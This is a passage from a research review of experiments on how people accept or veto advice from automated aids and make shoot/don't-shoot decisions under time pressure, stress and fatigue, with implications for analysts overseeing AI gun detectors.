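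The two pairs of rates for wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 18.2% and 8.3% cover only trials with wrong advice, and they come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, and background and trust in AI. On both measures, the cadets' rate of commission errors was less than half the other group's.

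Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including courses on AI, may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored 52% in practice with no time limit, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. Once the statistical model accounted for group, people who did better in practice were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against this explanation. But five practice trials measure skill very roughly, so adjusting for practice scores leaves much of the real difference in skill in place.

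Another difficulty is that the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much, because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They also accept that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI partly reflects the spread of AI tools since 2022. All the cadets attended a selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director contacted completed the survey, and those who did earned a little course credit. Any of these differences could have made the cadets more careful.

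The model's index of each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. Something else may have protected the cadets, such as motivation, skill or general training in decision-making. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate, surveyed in the same year, would be a better test of the effect of education, because comparisons of soldiers with students tend to bring in other differences. For example, *Leading the Convoy*, another study of reliance on human and automated advice, compared 29 members of special operations forces, whose average age was 38, with 126 undergraduates, whose average age was 19.

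Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias in the original survey's full sample of 9,000 followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned only a little about a subject become overconfident. If so, a short introductory course could make overseers more willing to accept bad advice. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, so it offers little evidence about people with real expertise.

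The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the adviser's testing. Some recommendations came with a note that the adviser had been extensively tested, others with a note that it was still in testing and training. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other, while civilians switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the note was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so cadets who heeded it weren't detecting errors, although the same rule would serve them well in real life.

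The rate at which the two groups wrongly vetoed good advice is less clear. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change, which would greatly overstate wrong vetoes. Without a reliable rate for accepting correct advice, we can't calculate d′, so we can't rule out that the cadets were just more reluctant to change their minds.

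The study also offers evidence on whether a machine's alert has the same effect as a dispatcher's report. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a human analyst. The rates for matched civilians were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people in the full survey did switch more often when the adviser was an AI. Whether the adviser is labelled an AI or a human seems to matter only slightly, which supports Taylor's prediction that the source of a wrong report makes little difference.

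### Time pressure and reliance on advice

Kahn's participants had a few seconds to identify each aircraft. The researchers varied difficulty by changing both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, which makes the effect of time hard to isolate. Experiments that change only the time available have produced conflicting results.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People with less time depended more on the aid, which improved joint performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. In related work by Rice and Keller, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with plenty of time often wrongly vetoed a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. People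 under time pressure tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. As its title indicates, the later paper finds this advantage to be limited.

By contrast, Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied less on automation when time was short, according to a literature review in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Showing them more about the automation's reasoning improved their decisions overall, but they were still less accurate with less time, perhaps because an explanation also takes time to read.

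Rosbach and colleagues' experiment is unusual because the participants were experts. The researchers asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

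In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. These commission errors occurred 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Time pressure therefore had no visible effect on their number, though counts this small could hide a moderate effect. When experts made these errors, they moved further from the truth with the countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Across all assessments with AI, the average weight they gave the AI's prediction also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

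Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without advice. The shift in weight is also hard to apply to a veto, because an analyst has to accept or reject a gun alert outright, while a pathologist can move an estimate halfway towards the AI's prediction. Giving the AI slightly more weight would therefore change only the analyst's borderline decisions. Despite these errors, the AI made the experts more accurate on average, both with the countdown and without it.

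These conflicting results may depend on which step a hurried person can most easily skip. If accepting advice takes one keypress and checking it means searching a cluttered picture, a hurried person will skip the check and rely on the machine more. If the person has already looked at the picture and the advice takes effort to read and weigh, the advice is easier to skip. This is a conjecture, because these experiments varied the total time available and not the effort each step required. A method from Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* could help test it. Participants uncovered X-ray images of luggage bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much each person had inspected before deciding.

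Even when hurrying increases reliance, the result can be good or bad. Suppose an overseer who checks a case personally is right in 90% of cases with ample time and 75% in a hurry. The table shows the overall share of correct decisions, using invented values.

| | The machine is right 95% of the time | The machine is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time, overseer accepts 20% of advice unchecked | 91% | 84% |
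| Short time, overseer still accepts 20% unchecked | 79% | 72% |
| Short time, overseer accepts 60% unchecked | 87% | 66% |

Accepting more advice unchecked recovers most of the performance an overseer loses by hurrying if the machine is accurate, but reduces performance further if it is inaccurate. Rice and colleagues found this pattern. Telling overseers of a very accurate system to be more sceptical under time pressure would therefore make their decisions worse. For gun alerts, the relevant measure of accuracy is the share of alerts that are correct. That share can be low even for a detector that classifies nearly every frame correctly, because almost none of the frames contain a gun.

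### Aids that tell soldiers friend from enemy

Armies have studied automated identification for longer than police forces have, mainly to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) comes closest to putting AI advice in a use-of-force simulator. Gardony and colleagues recruited 36 active-duty American soldiers and analysed results from 29. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to classify it as friend or enemy by the pattern on its uniform. Soldiers also watched nearby windows for civilians. They took 3.3 seconds on average to decide.

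In one block of trials, the soldiers saw only a box around the figure. In the others, a simulated AI also showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy, using either a filling bar or a row of ten dots. This estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. It made no clear difference to the overall error rate. With only the box and a clear uniform pattern, the soldiers were reluctant to call anyone an enemy, and they were usually right when they did. The AI's estimate removed this caution for figures that started far away. With the dots, about 33% of the soldiers' "enemy" judgements about these figures were wrong, compared with 18% with the box alone.

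The margins of error on those two percentages overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the AI more when they can't see well and rely on their own eyes when they can see well. That resembles the drone experiments, in which the least confident people deferred most. But the researchers didn't report separately how often soldiers accepted correct and incorrect estimates, so readers can't calculate a veto rate from the experiment. A programming error also delayed responses for distant figures by about a second, so the researchers couldn't analyze how the AI affected speed.

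Two other studies found that the behaviour of an aid changes how much evidence people demand. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images with software that marked possible targets. When the software was more reliable, the analysts identified more real targets but also mistook more other things for targets. Their criterion had moved, but their sensitivity seemed unchanged. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers worked in an immersive simulator with an aid that highlighted human figures. The aid was sometimes more likely to highlight enemies and sometimes more likely to highlight friends. The soldiers' criterion moved with this bias, though less far than the odds justified. The aid also helped them find figures, especially at night, and they were better at telling friend from enemy among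 the figures it had highlighted.

The closest experiment to a police case is a live-fire study in a Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003). Twelve American soldiers trained as military police wore goggles that dimmed their vision and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. The number of friendly targets they shot depended strongly on the aid's reliability and on how well they could see. Neither factor significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed, and using the aid did not slow them down in practice. However, the participants were soldiers telling friendly troops from enemy troops, whereas police may have to decide whether a member of the public is holding a gun or a phone.

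A machine might also advise people where to go in a civilian emergency. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality simulation of a mass shooting at a university. After getting lost twice, a robot urges participants to hide instead of using a nearby exit, then leads them towards the gunman. The simulation could show how far people follow bad advice when they feel in danger, but participants never decide whether to shoot.

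Several of these aids identify only friends, so users can mistake the absence of a signal for evidence of a threat. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested a rifle attachment that lit up when the user aimed at a friendly soldier carrying a transponder. If the light stayed off, the target might be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder had failed. A soldier who shoots because the light is off has no explicit recommendation to veto, but the harm is the same as from a commission error.

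Bryant and Smith compared this attachment with a handheld map of friendly positions. Their 24 volunteers, mostly research staff and students, guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game and had to shoot only enemies. With either aid, they shot fewer friendly soldiers and a slightly larger share of the enemies. In a second experiment with 24 people, the researchers made the map lag ten seconds behind real movements. Participants then shot significantly more friendly soldiers, whether or not the researchers had told them about the delay.

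That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train overseers by telling them about a machine's faults, but Canadian research on rifle aids found that such a warning can have an effect. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that soldiers who knew which kind of target an aid favoured were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Soldiers can use this kind of warning immediately. If they know that an aid mostly highlights enemies, they can treat a highlighted figure as more likely to be one. Knowing that a map is ten seconds old is harder to use, because they still have to work out where each friend has walked since, with a figure already in their sights.

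## What stress does to the decision

In the experiments with drones and aircraft, people judged targets from a safe seat, and a wrong answer had little or no consequence for them. An officer deciding whether a man is holding a gun may be about to get shot. Researchers can't recreate that danger, so they use milder threats, such as a plastic pellet in the leg. Participants in these studies get no advice from a machine, but the results are relevant to vetoes because they show how people make quick yes-or-no decisions under stress. Only some of that stress has a counterpart in an operations centre.

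### How researchers create stress and check it

Arne Nieuwenhuys, Raôul Oudejans and colleagues in the Netherlands ran several of the main experiments. In *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans had seven officers complete the same shooting exercise twice, once against a harmless opponent and once against one who occasionally shot back with coloured soap cartridges. For video scenes, the group later used a "shootback cannon", which fires 15-millimetre plastic projectiles at the officer's legs by air pressure. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect came towards the officer with either a plastic knife or an electrified one. Canadian researchers, whose study is discussed below, put officers in a vest and belt that gave an electric shock when a laser pistol hit them. They gave each officer a weak shock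 beforehand and warned that a hit in the scenario would bring the strongest.

To check that such threats work, researchers usually ask people how anxious they felt and record their heart rate. The two measures don't always agree. When the cannon was on, officers' anxiety ratings rose much more clearly than their heart rates. Heart rate also rises when people move. In the Canadian study, it averaged 75 beats a minute at rest and 124 on the way to the suspect's door, before the officer had met anyone. Both anticipation and walking presumably contributed to that rise.

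### A greater readiness to shoot

The cannon experiment is the most useful here, because officers had to aim and also decide whether to shoot. *Shoot or don't shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) tested 36 Dutch officers with an average of 15 years' service. The details below come from *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter summary of the experiment. Each officer held a laser-fitted pistol and stood five metres from a life-size screen. Suspects appeared suddenly from behind objects and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. Each officer did 48 trials with the cannon on and 48 with it off, in varying order. With the cannon on, each was hit five to seven times.

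| | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Shot a surrendering suspect | 11.8% | 18.3% |
| Average time to shoot an armed suspect | 493 ms | 467 ms |
| Shot accuracy | 83.7% | 78.1% |

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026), a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, is the source of the error rates and accuracy figures. The review describes the increase in wrongful shots as nearly a doubling, but the increase is about 55%. If half the trials showed a surrendering suspect, wrongful shots rose from 102 to 158 out of 864 chances.

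Nieuwenhuys and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards shooting: stress lowered the criterion (c), so officers needed less evidence to fire. It is harder to show that their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. Suppose they shot 95% of armed suspects with the cannon off. A change in the criterion alone should have raised that share to about 97% with the cannon on. If it stayed at 95%, d′ fell by about 0.28, and the officers had become slightly worse at telling the two kinds of suspect apart. These two outcomes differ by about one correct shot for every two officers. As in Taylor's experiment, armed suspects who are easy to recognise make a poor test of discrimination.

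The timing of the wrongful shots gives better evidence for a bias. They came roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds sooner than correct shots at armed suspects. If officers had fired because they mistook empty hands for a gun, those shots should have taken at least as long as the correct ones. Many officers also said that with the cannon on, they often shot at the first sight of a suspect. In diffusion-model terms, they seem to have started some trials so close to the "shoot" boundary that almost anything could push them over it. This is an inference from average times, not a fit of the model. If it is right, stress works differently from a false weapon report, which mainly distorted the evidence in Johnson and colleagues' study, and a little extra time should do more to correct the effect of stress than that of a false report.

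Anxiety may not be the whole explanation, however. The cannon fired only when the suspect was armed, so officers could be hit by a pellet if they hesitated over an armed suspect, but not if they shot a surrendering one. Officers who thought a fast shot might spare them a pellet had a reason to shoot sooner, just as Johnson's students leaned towards shooting when it earned more points. The experiment can't separate the effect of anxiety from the effect of this incentive. Trainers would need a different remedy for each, because calming people down doesn't change the consequences of their mistakes.

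### What happens to gaze

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues conclude that frightened officers shot the wrong people because they acted on what they expected to see, even though they saw much the same things as they did without the cannon. Twenty of the 36 officers wore eye trackers, and the cannon made no significant difference to when they first looked at the suspect or how much they scanned the scene beforehand. The only change was that they looked at armed suspects for slightly less time (372 milliseconds with the cannon, 394 without), which faster shooting would produce anyway.

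Stress may still affect gaze in other settings, since these officers had only half a second to respond to each suspect and so had little time to look anywhere else. In the 2010 pilot study, in which seven officers faced a live opponent, officers blinked three times as often under fire and made themselves smaller to avoid being hit, but their eyes were closed for only 2.6% of the time, up from 0.7%. Li and Cui also describe a virtual-reality study by Tawa (2023) of 49 American police trainees. Under high stress, trainees who believed more strongly that races differ in their basic nature looked longer at Black suspects, which was associated with more wrongful shots and lower sensitivity. Trainees with weaker beliefs of this kind showed the opposite pattern. Stress may therefore impair the ability to tell threats from non-threats in some people and some scenes, even if the Dutch officers mostly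 showed a change in readiness to shoot.

Stress probably increases wrongful shots, but the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain. Li and Cui call the increase a consistent finding, but the direct evidence in their review is weaker than that suggests, because the clearest figures come from two experiments by the same Dutch group with the same kind of cannon.

### Baldwin's officers at the apartment door

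Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *A Reasonable Officer*, used one long scenario with live actors instead of many short videos. They sent 122 serving Canadian officers, each alone, to an apartment where a drunk man had broken his probation conditions. The man picked up a knife, held it to his own throat and threatened suicide. Whatever the officer said, the man eventually threw the knife down. A little later he pulled out a gun and fired, and the officer shot him. At that moment a bystander pointed a phone at the officer and said he was filming.

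The officers' heart rates peaked at an average of 150 beats a minute in the critical phase. About 88% reported some tunnel vision, and 91% felt to some degree that they were acting on autopilot. Thirty-four officers (27.9%) made at least one lethal-force error. Nine shot the man while he was threatening only himself with the knife, 20 shot the bystander, and five did both.

The phone is the closer parallel to a machine's false alarm, since the officer mistakes a harmless object for a weapon. The scene also shows how strongly context can prepare people for that mistake, because someone had just shot at them. The man with the knife, by contrast, really was armed, and the error was deciding that a weapon called for a shot. An analyst makes a similar mistake by confirming a correctly detected gun without noticing that the person carrying it is a police officer.

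Every officer went through the same stressful scene, so nobody can tell how many would have made these errors while calm. Baldwin and colleagues could only compare more aroused officers with less aroused ones. Heart rate didn't predict performance, but an index of bodily arousal calculated from the heartbeat did so weakly (its correlation with the overall score was −0.29). Each additional point on the index was associated with 25% higher odds of shooting the man with the knife, but the index had no detectable relation to shooting the bystander.

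Even the link between arousal and the knife error is hard to interpret. The researchers measured arousal from when an officer noticed the knife until the officer touched the man, which took about three minutes on average. If an officer shot him early, part of that measurement came after the shooting. High arousal could therefore have contributed to the shooting or resulted from it.

### When more training goes with more errors

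Baldwin and colleagues sorted the officers into eight levels of training, from two in-service courses at the lowest to the tactical team at the highest. Officers with more training performed better overall, with average scores of about 50% at the lowest level and 74% in the tactical team. But each step up was also associated with 37% higher odds of shooting the man who was threatening suicide. For an officer at average risk, one step would raise the chance of this error from about 11% to 15%. Training had no clear relation to shooting the bystander.

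The 37% figure is very uncertain because it rests on the 14 officers who made the error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 88% per level, which over the seven steps from bottom to top ranges from almost no difference to an 84-fold difference in odds. The p-value was 0.048, which would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three predictors. The tactical officers also had a lower overall rate of lethal-force errors (14%) than the whole group.

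Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that training made officers shoot the man, because nobody assigned them to their training at random. Officers who apply to tactical teams, and the ones commanders choose, may already be readier to use force. Highly trained officers may also get the most dangerous calls and learn from those, rather than from their courses, that knives are dangerous. The researchers adjusted for years of service, but that doesn't remove either difference. The top levels of their scale also contain quite different people, including firearms instructors, crisis negotiators and air marshals.

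Baldwin and colleagues suggest that training may teach officers a shortcut, that a weapon automatically justifies lethal force, and that they fall back on it when they have no time to think. This is plausible, and it would matter for machine alerts too, because a drill that pairs "gun detected" with "confirm" could build the same kind of habit. To test the idea, researchers would need to randomly assign officers to different courses, then give them scenes in which an armed person is no threat to others. The finding still gives trainers a reason to score each kind of error separately, because an overall score could rise from 50% to 74% even as the most serious error became more common.

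### Whether practising under stress helps

If stress changes decisions, practising under stress is the obvious remedy. Oudejans and colleagues first tried this with basketball and darts players, who coped better with pressure after training with mild anxiety. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) then divided 27 police officers into two groups. One group practised against an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges, and the other practised without return fire. Before training, both groups shot less accurately when the opponent fired at them. After training, the group that had practised under fire no longer did.

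*Complex Motor Learning and Police Training* (Di Nota and Huhta, 2019) reports that the benefit was still there four months later, but by then the officers who had trained without return fire did equally well under fire. They may have caught up through experience on the job or through the tests themselves, which exposed both groups to return fire three times. Either way, the study supports the claim that stressful practice produces faster gains, but not that it gives a lasting advantage.

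It also tells us little about vetoes. The training improved the officers' aim, but they always had to shoot the person in front of them, so their judgement was never tested. The group's later study, *Persistence of threat-induced errors in police officers' shooting decisions* (2015), did test it. Li and Cui report that the study had 57 officers in four groups. Over three weeks, 16 practised on video with a high threat, 18 on video with a low threat and 13 in live scenarios with a high threat, while the other ten formed a control group. Threat raised wrongful shots from 9.7% to 16.5%, and it still raised them after training. No trained group reduced its errors under threat significantly more than the control group did.

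The groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But it is the most direct test of whether stressful practice protects shooting decisions, and it found no protection. Li and Cui conclude that aiming and deciding are largely separate skills, and that short practice changes coordination more easily than expectations of threat. Practice with return fire may even strengthen the expectation that makes people shoot too soon, because it repeatedly teaches them that hesitation hurts.

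Experienced specialists seem to stay calmer. Li and Cui describe a 2016 study by Landman, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans in which ordinary officers' anxiety scores rose from 3.07 to 4.65 under threat, while those of arrest-team members rose only from 1.88 to 1.99. The specialists' accuracy stayed at about 81%. But arrest teams select their members, so these officers may have been calm before their training. Baldwin and colleagues found no relation between training level and bodily stress. In their study, officers with longer service had lower heart rates but performed no better.

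### Breathing and biofeedback

Another approach trains the body's reaction to stress instead of the shooting. Judith Andersen, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues developed a programme based on heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. The heart speeds up slightly when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out, and slow, deep breathing makes this variation larger. A sensor shows officers the effect as they breathe, a technique called biofeedback. Over four days, they practise this breathing before, during and after increasingly difficult live scenarios, and they also rehearse their responses mentally.

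Di Nota and Huhta report that the programme reduced shooting errors among special forces and frontline officers, and that the officers' bodies recovered faster from stressful scenarios up to 18 months later. Stressful practice alone has not produced results this good. But the officers also got several days of decision-making practice with feedback from instructors, so the improvement can't be attributed to breathing. Di Nota helped run one of these trials, so a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

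*Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* (Michela, van Peer and colleagues, 2022) cites a Dutch survey in which officers generally disliked classroom breathing lessons and reported little improvement in managing stress. The paper's alternative was a game in which zombies approached the player in a virtual car park. A radio dispatcher identified the hostile ones by body shape and eye colour. The eye colour was always right but visible only from close up. The body shape was easy to see from a distance, but it became less reliable during the game, until it was right only half the time. If the player breathed too fast, the game removed their peripheral vision.

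Nine male police trainers played ten sessions in four weeks, five with the breathing feedback. Eight improved their breathing control and kept the skill in sessions without the feedback. They also got better at the game, but there was no comparison group, so that improvement could have come from practice alone. The set-up is promising for research on vetoes because players had to wait for good evidence while a plausible cue prompted them to fire. A proper test would compare a group that gets the breathing feedback in every session with a group that never gets it.

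The most recent overview is Andersen, Chan and colleagues (2026), *Heart rate variability in police research*, which covers 58 studies and 4,764 participants. In general, officers whose heart rate variability fell more in demanding situations performed worse, and breathing exercises were associated with better recovery and performance. The studies used such different measures and methods that the reviewers did not combine their results, and they gave weak studies as much weight as strong ones. One exception to the general pattern is a study of 19 German recruits, in which neither heart rate variability beforehand nor its fall under stress predicted shooting accuracy.

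Slow breathing itself raises heart rate variability, so a higher reading after a breathing course may show only that people are breathing slowly, not that they decide better. A trial therefore needs to measure their decisions directly. Movement and speech also distort the readings. Andersen and colleagues advise against using heart rate variability to select staff or judge whether someone is fit for duty, which should rule out using wristband readings to decide which analysts can be trusted with a veto.

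### Tired people at screens

Fatigue is less dramatic than return fire but far more common in monitoring work. Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, tested its effect on 20 American infantry soldiers. On one day each soldier spent 49 minutes at a screen, pressing a button for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3. On another day he watched a documentary about trains for as long. After each session he went to a live-fire range, where targets popped up for 0.6 seconds. White lines on each target showed whether he should shoot it, and he was supposed to shoot 80% of them.

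Soldiers made decision errors at a rate of 32% after the documentary and 48% after the digit task. Their shots landed just as close to the centre as before, so anyone who checked only their marksmanship would have thought them fit to work. Physical exertion may impair marksmanship instead of decisions, or impair both. *Effects of stress and fatigue on police officer response and recall* (Hope, 2016) cites evidence that exertion makes shooting less accurate.

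The digit task may have trained the soldiers to respond by habit as well as tiring them. They had to press a button for eight digits out of nine, then shoot at eight targets out of ten on the range, so some of the extra errors could come from habit rather than fatigue. After the digit task, the soldiers who shot fastest made the most wrongful shots, which fits either explanation. A demanding task that doesn't build this habit, such as mental arithmetic, would help to separate the two.

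For overseers, habit could matter as much as fatigue, and it could lead them to wrongly confirm or wrongly veto. Someone who confirms correct alerts all morning may confirm the next false alarm too. If a gun detector raises mostly false alarms, its analysts would get into the habit of vetoing, and the error to worry about at the end of a shift would be vetoing an alert about a real gun.

### Which of these effects reach a desk

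An analyst in an operations centre won't duck, turn away or lose aim because someone is firing at them. The shift towards shooting may also depend partly on being in danger. In the electrified-knife experiment, the more threatening knife made officers shoot earlier when they really fired, but not when they only said aloud at what point they would fire. It didn't change their estimates of the suspect's distance either, so danger seems to have affected what they did more than what they perceived. An analyst who clicks "confirm" is arguably closer to the officer who answers aloud, though the click, unlike the answer, can send armed police to a school.

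People working at a desk still face time pressure and heavy workloads. As the previous section described, the evidence is mixed on whether hurry makes people rely more on a machine. Attentional control theory, which many of these researchers use, suggests how worry could add to the problem, and it isn't limited to worry about being shot. According to the theory, anxiety takes up attention that a person needs for the task and weakens the control that holds back automatic responses. People can compensate by trying harder, but someone already watching 40 cameras has less effort to spare.

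Fear of blame is probably the strongest worry an analyst shares with an officer, but simulators largely leave it out. Baldwin and colleagues point out that the officers in their study knew they wouldn't face investigation, prosecution or job loss. A shock belt reproduces only the fear of physical harm, which an analyst doesn't have.

If stress pushes people towards the answer that protects them, its effect will depend on the job. For an officer under fire, that answer is to shoot. For a school security analyst, it may be to accept the alert, because the blame for a false alarm is spread across the software, the school and the police, while the blame for dismissing a real gun falls on one person. An air-defence crew that dreads shooting down an airliner might instead reject a correct warning. No experiment described here tests this prediction. A centre could run a simple test by giving analysts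 the same set of alerts twice, once in private and once knowing that a supervisor will review each decision by name, and comparing how many correct and false alerts they accept each time.

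## Trials of shoot/don't-shoot training

In the Dutch trials, practice under threat steadied officers' aim but did not reduce their wrongful shots. Other researchers have tried to train the decision whether to shoot. Some teach officers where to look, and some drill people in holding back a response. The largest trial, in Chicago, taught officers to think of other explanations for what they were seeing. These trials differ in what the comparison group did and in whether the test was hard enough to produce wrongful shots. Both differences affect how much a trainer of overseers can learn from them.

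### Teaching officers where to look

Faces attract attention, but a person needs their hands to use a gun, so gaze training tries to teach ordinary officers to look at a suspect's hands and hips. *When failure is not an option* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) cites earlier research in which special-forces officers looked there, while experienced patrol officers looked mostly at the face.

Heusler and Sutter, of the German Police University, developed a 90-minute gaze lesson and tested it in late 2020. Their 2022 paper, *Shoot or don't shoot*, shares its main title with the Dutch cannon experiment but reports a separate study. They randomly assigned four classes of police cadets to the gaze lesson and four to a traditional firearms lesson. In the gaze lesson, cadets learned to watch the hands and hips, to keep the muzzle low so that the pistol didn't block their view, and to keep both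 eyes open. They then practised on silhouettes and life-size photographs of people holding various objects. The traditional lesson taught speed and accuracy, with squares and circles as targets. Every cadet fired 30 live rounds.

Cadets took one test before the lesson and another straight after it, both with live ammunition. They watched life-size videos of a man who drew either a silver pistol or something harmless, such as a red passport, and pointed it at them. If it was a pistol, they had two seconds to fire. Each test contained one scored scene of each kind, plus an unscored scene to make the sequence harder to predict. Of the 95 cadets who volunteered, 60 had usable results from both tests. The counts below follow from the paper's figures for individual progress, overall accuracy and exclusions.

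| | Gaze lesson, before | Gaze lesson, after | Traditional lesson, before | Traditional lesson, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to shoot the armed man | 12 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 6 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Shot the unarmed man | 11 of 35 | 3 of 35 | 10 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The gaze lesson reduced failures to shoot significantly more than the traditional lesson did. Part of that advantage reflects a worse start, since about a third of the gaze group failed to shoot in the first test, compared with about a quarter of the traditional group. All 12 gaze cadets who had failed got it right in the second test, compared with three of the six in the traditional group, where one other cadet got worse. The evidence is weaker than a trial of 60 people would normally provide, because cadets in the same class share instructors and habits, and only four classes received each lesson.

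Wrongful shots fell steeply and by about the same amount in both groups. The traditional lesson contained no people or weapons, so it is very unlikely to have taught cadets to recognise a passport. Heusler and Sutter suspect that cadets learned from the first test. A cadet who shot a man holding a wallet in that test is likely to be more careful a couple of hours later. They conclude that the lesson itself did not improve cadets' ability to tell harmless objects from dangerous ones or to hold back a shot.

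Without the traditional group, the trial would have appeared to show that 90 minutes of gaze training cut wrongful shots by nearly three quarters. Anyone who trains overseers could be misled in the same way without a comparison group.

### Faster shots and no wrongful ones

Olma and colleagues then tested a shorter version of the lesson twice. The first trial involved 45 senior officers with an average of 13 years' service. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) describes the second, which involved 52 second-year cadets. Both trials improved on the original design because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned individuals, not classes, to the two kinds of training. They also replaced the lecture with a video, so everyone in a group got the same instruction. Participants then practised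 with a gas-powered replica pistol on targets that gradually became more realistic. The whole session, including both tests, took 50 minutes.

| | Gaze training, before | Gaze training, after | Traditional training, before | Traditional training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers: average time to first shot | 969 ms | 551 ms | 948 ms | 931 ms |
| Senior officers: failed to shoot an armed suspect | 5 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 2 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
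| Senior officers: shot an unarmed suspect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cadets: average time to first shot | 1,115 ms | 824 ms | 1,012 ms | 1,159 ms |
| Cadets: failed to shoot an armed suspect | 2 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 5 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Cadets: shot an unarmed suspect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After gaze training, the senior officers shot armed suspects about 0.4 seconds sooner, and the cadets about 0.3 seconds sooner. Both groups also hit the suspects sooner. The groups with traditional training did not get significantly faster at either. The gain in speed is probably real, because the second trial reproduced the result of the first.

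The two trials provide little evidence, however, about whether training helps people hold fire. Participants met 194 unarmed suspects in scored scenes and shot none of them, which left no errors for training to reduce. This result also doesn't prove that trained cadets would never shoot an unarmed suspect. Each of the 27 trained cadets faced only one unarmed suspect after training, and a group with a true error rate of 10% would get through 27 such scenes without a mistake about 6% of the time.

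The gain in speed is also ambiguous. In the diffusion model, people can respond sooner because evidence builds up faster, as it should if they are already looking at the right hand. They can also respond sooner because they settle for less evidence or start out closer to "shoot". In a harder test, people would make fewer wrongful shots if evidence built up faster, but more if either of the other two changes explained the gain. Researchers can only distinguish these explanations by looking at errors, and participants made too few. The researchers attribute the gain to better gaze, but none of the three German trials lists where people looked as an outcome. The researchers used the eye-tracking glasses to record whether an eye was closed and to film the scene from the participant's viewpoint.

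Two of the cadets shot before they could have identified the gun. Olma and colleagues counted these shots as failures to respond correctly to an armed suspect, because the man turned out to have a gun. Under Heusler and Sutter's rules, they would have been wrongful shots. A cadet who fires that early is guessing, and the same guess in another scene would have hit someone holding a phone. An analyst overseeing an AI makes the same mistake when they confirm an alert before the evidence is clear and happen to be right. If a trial scored only final outcomes, this would count as a success.

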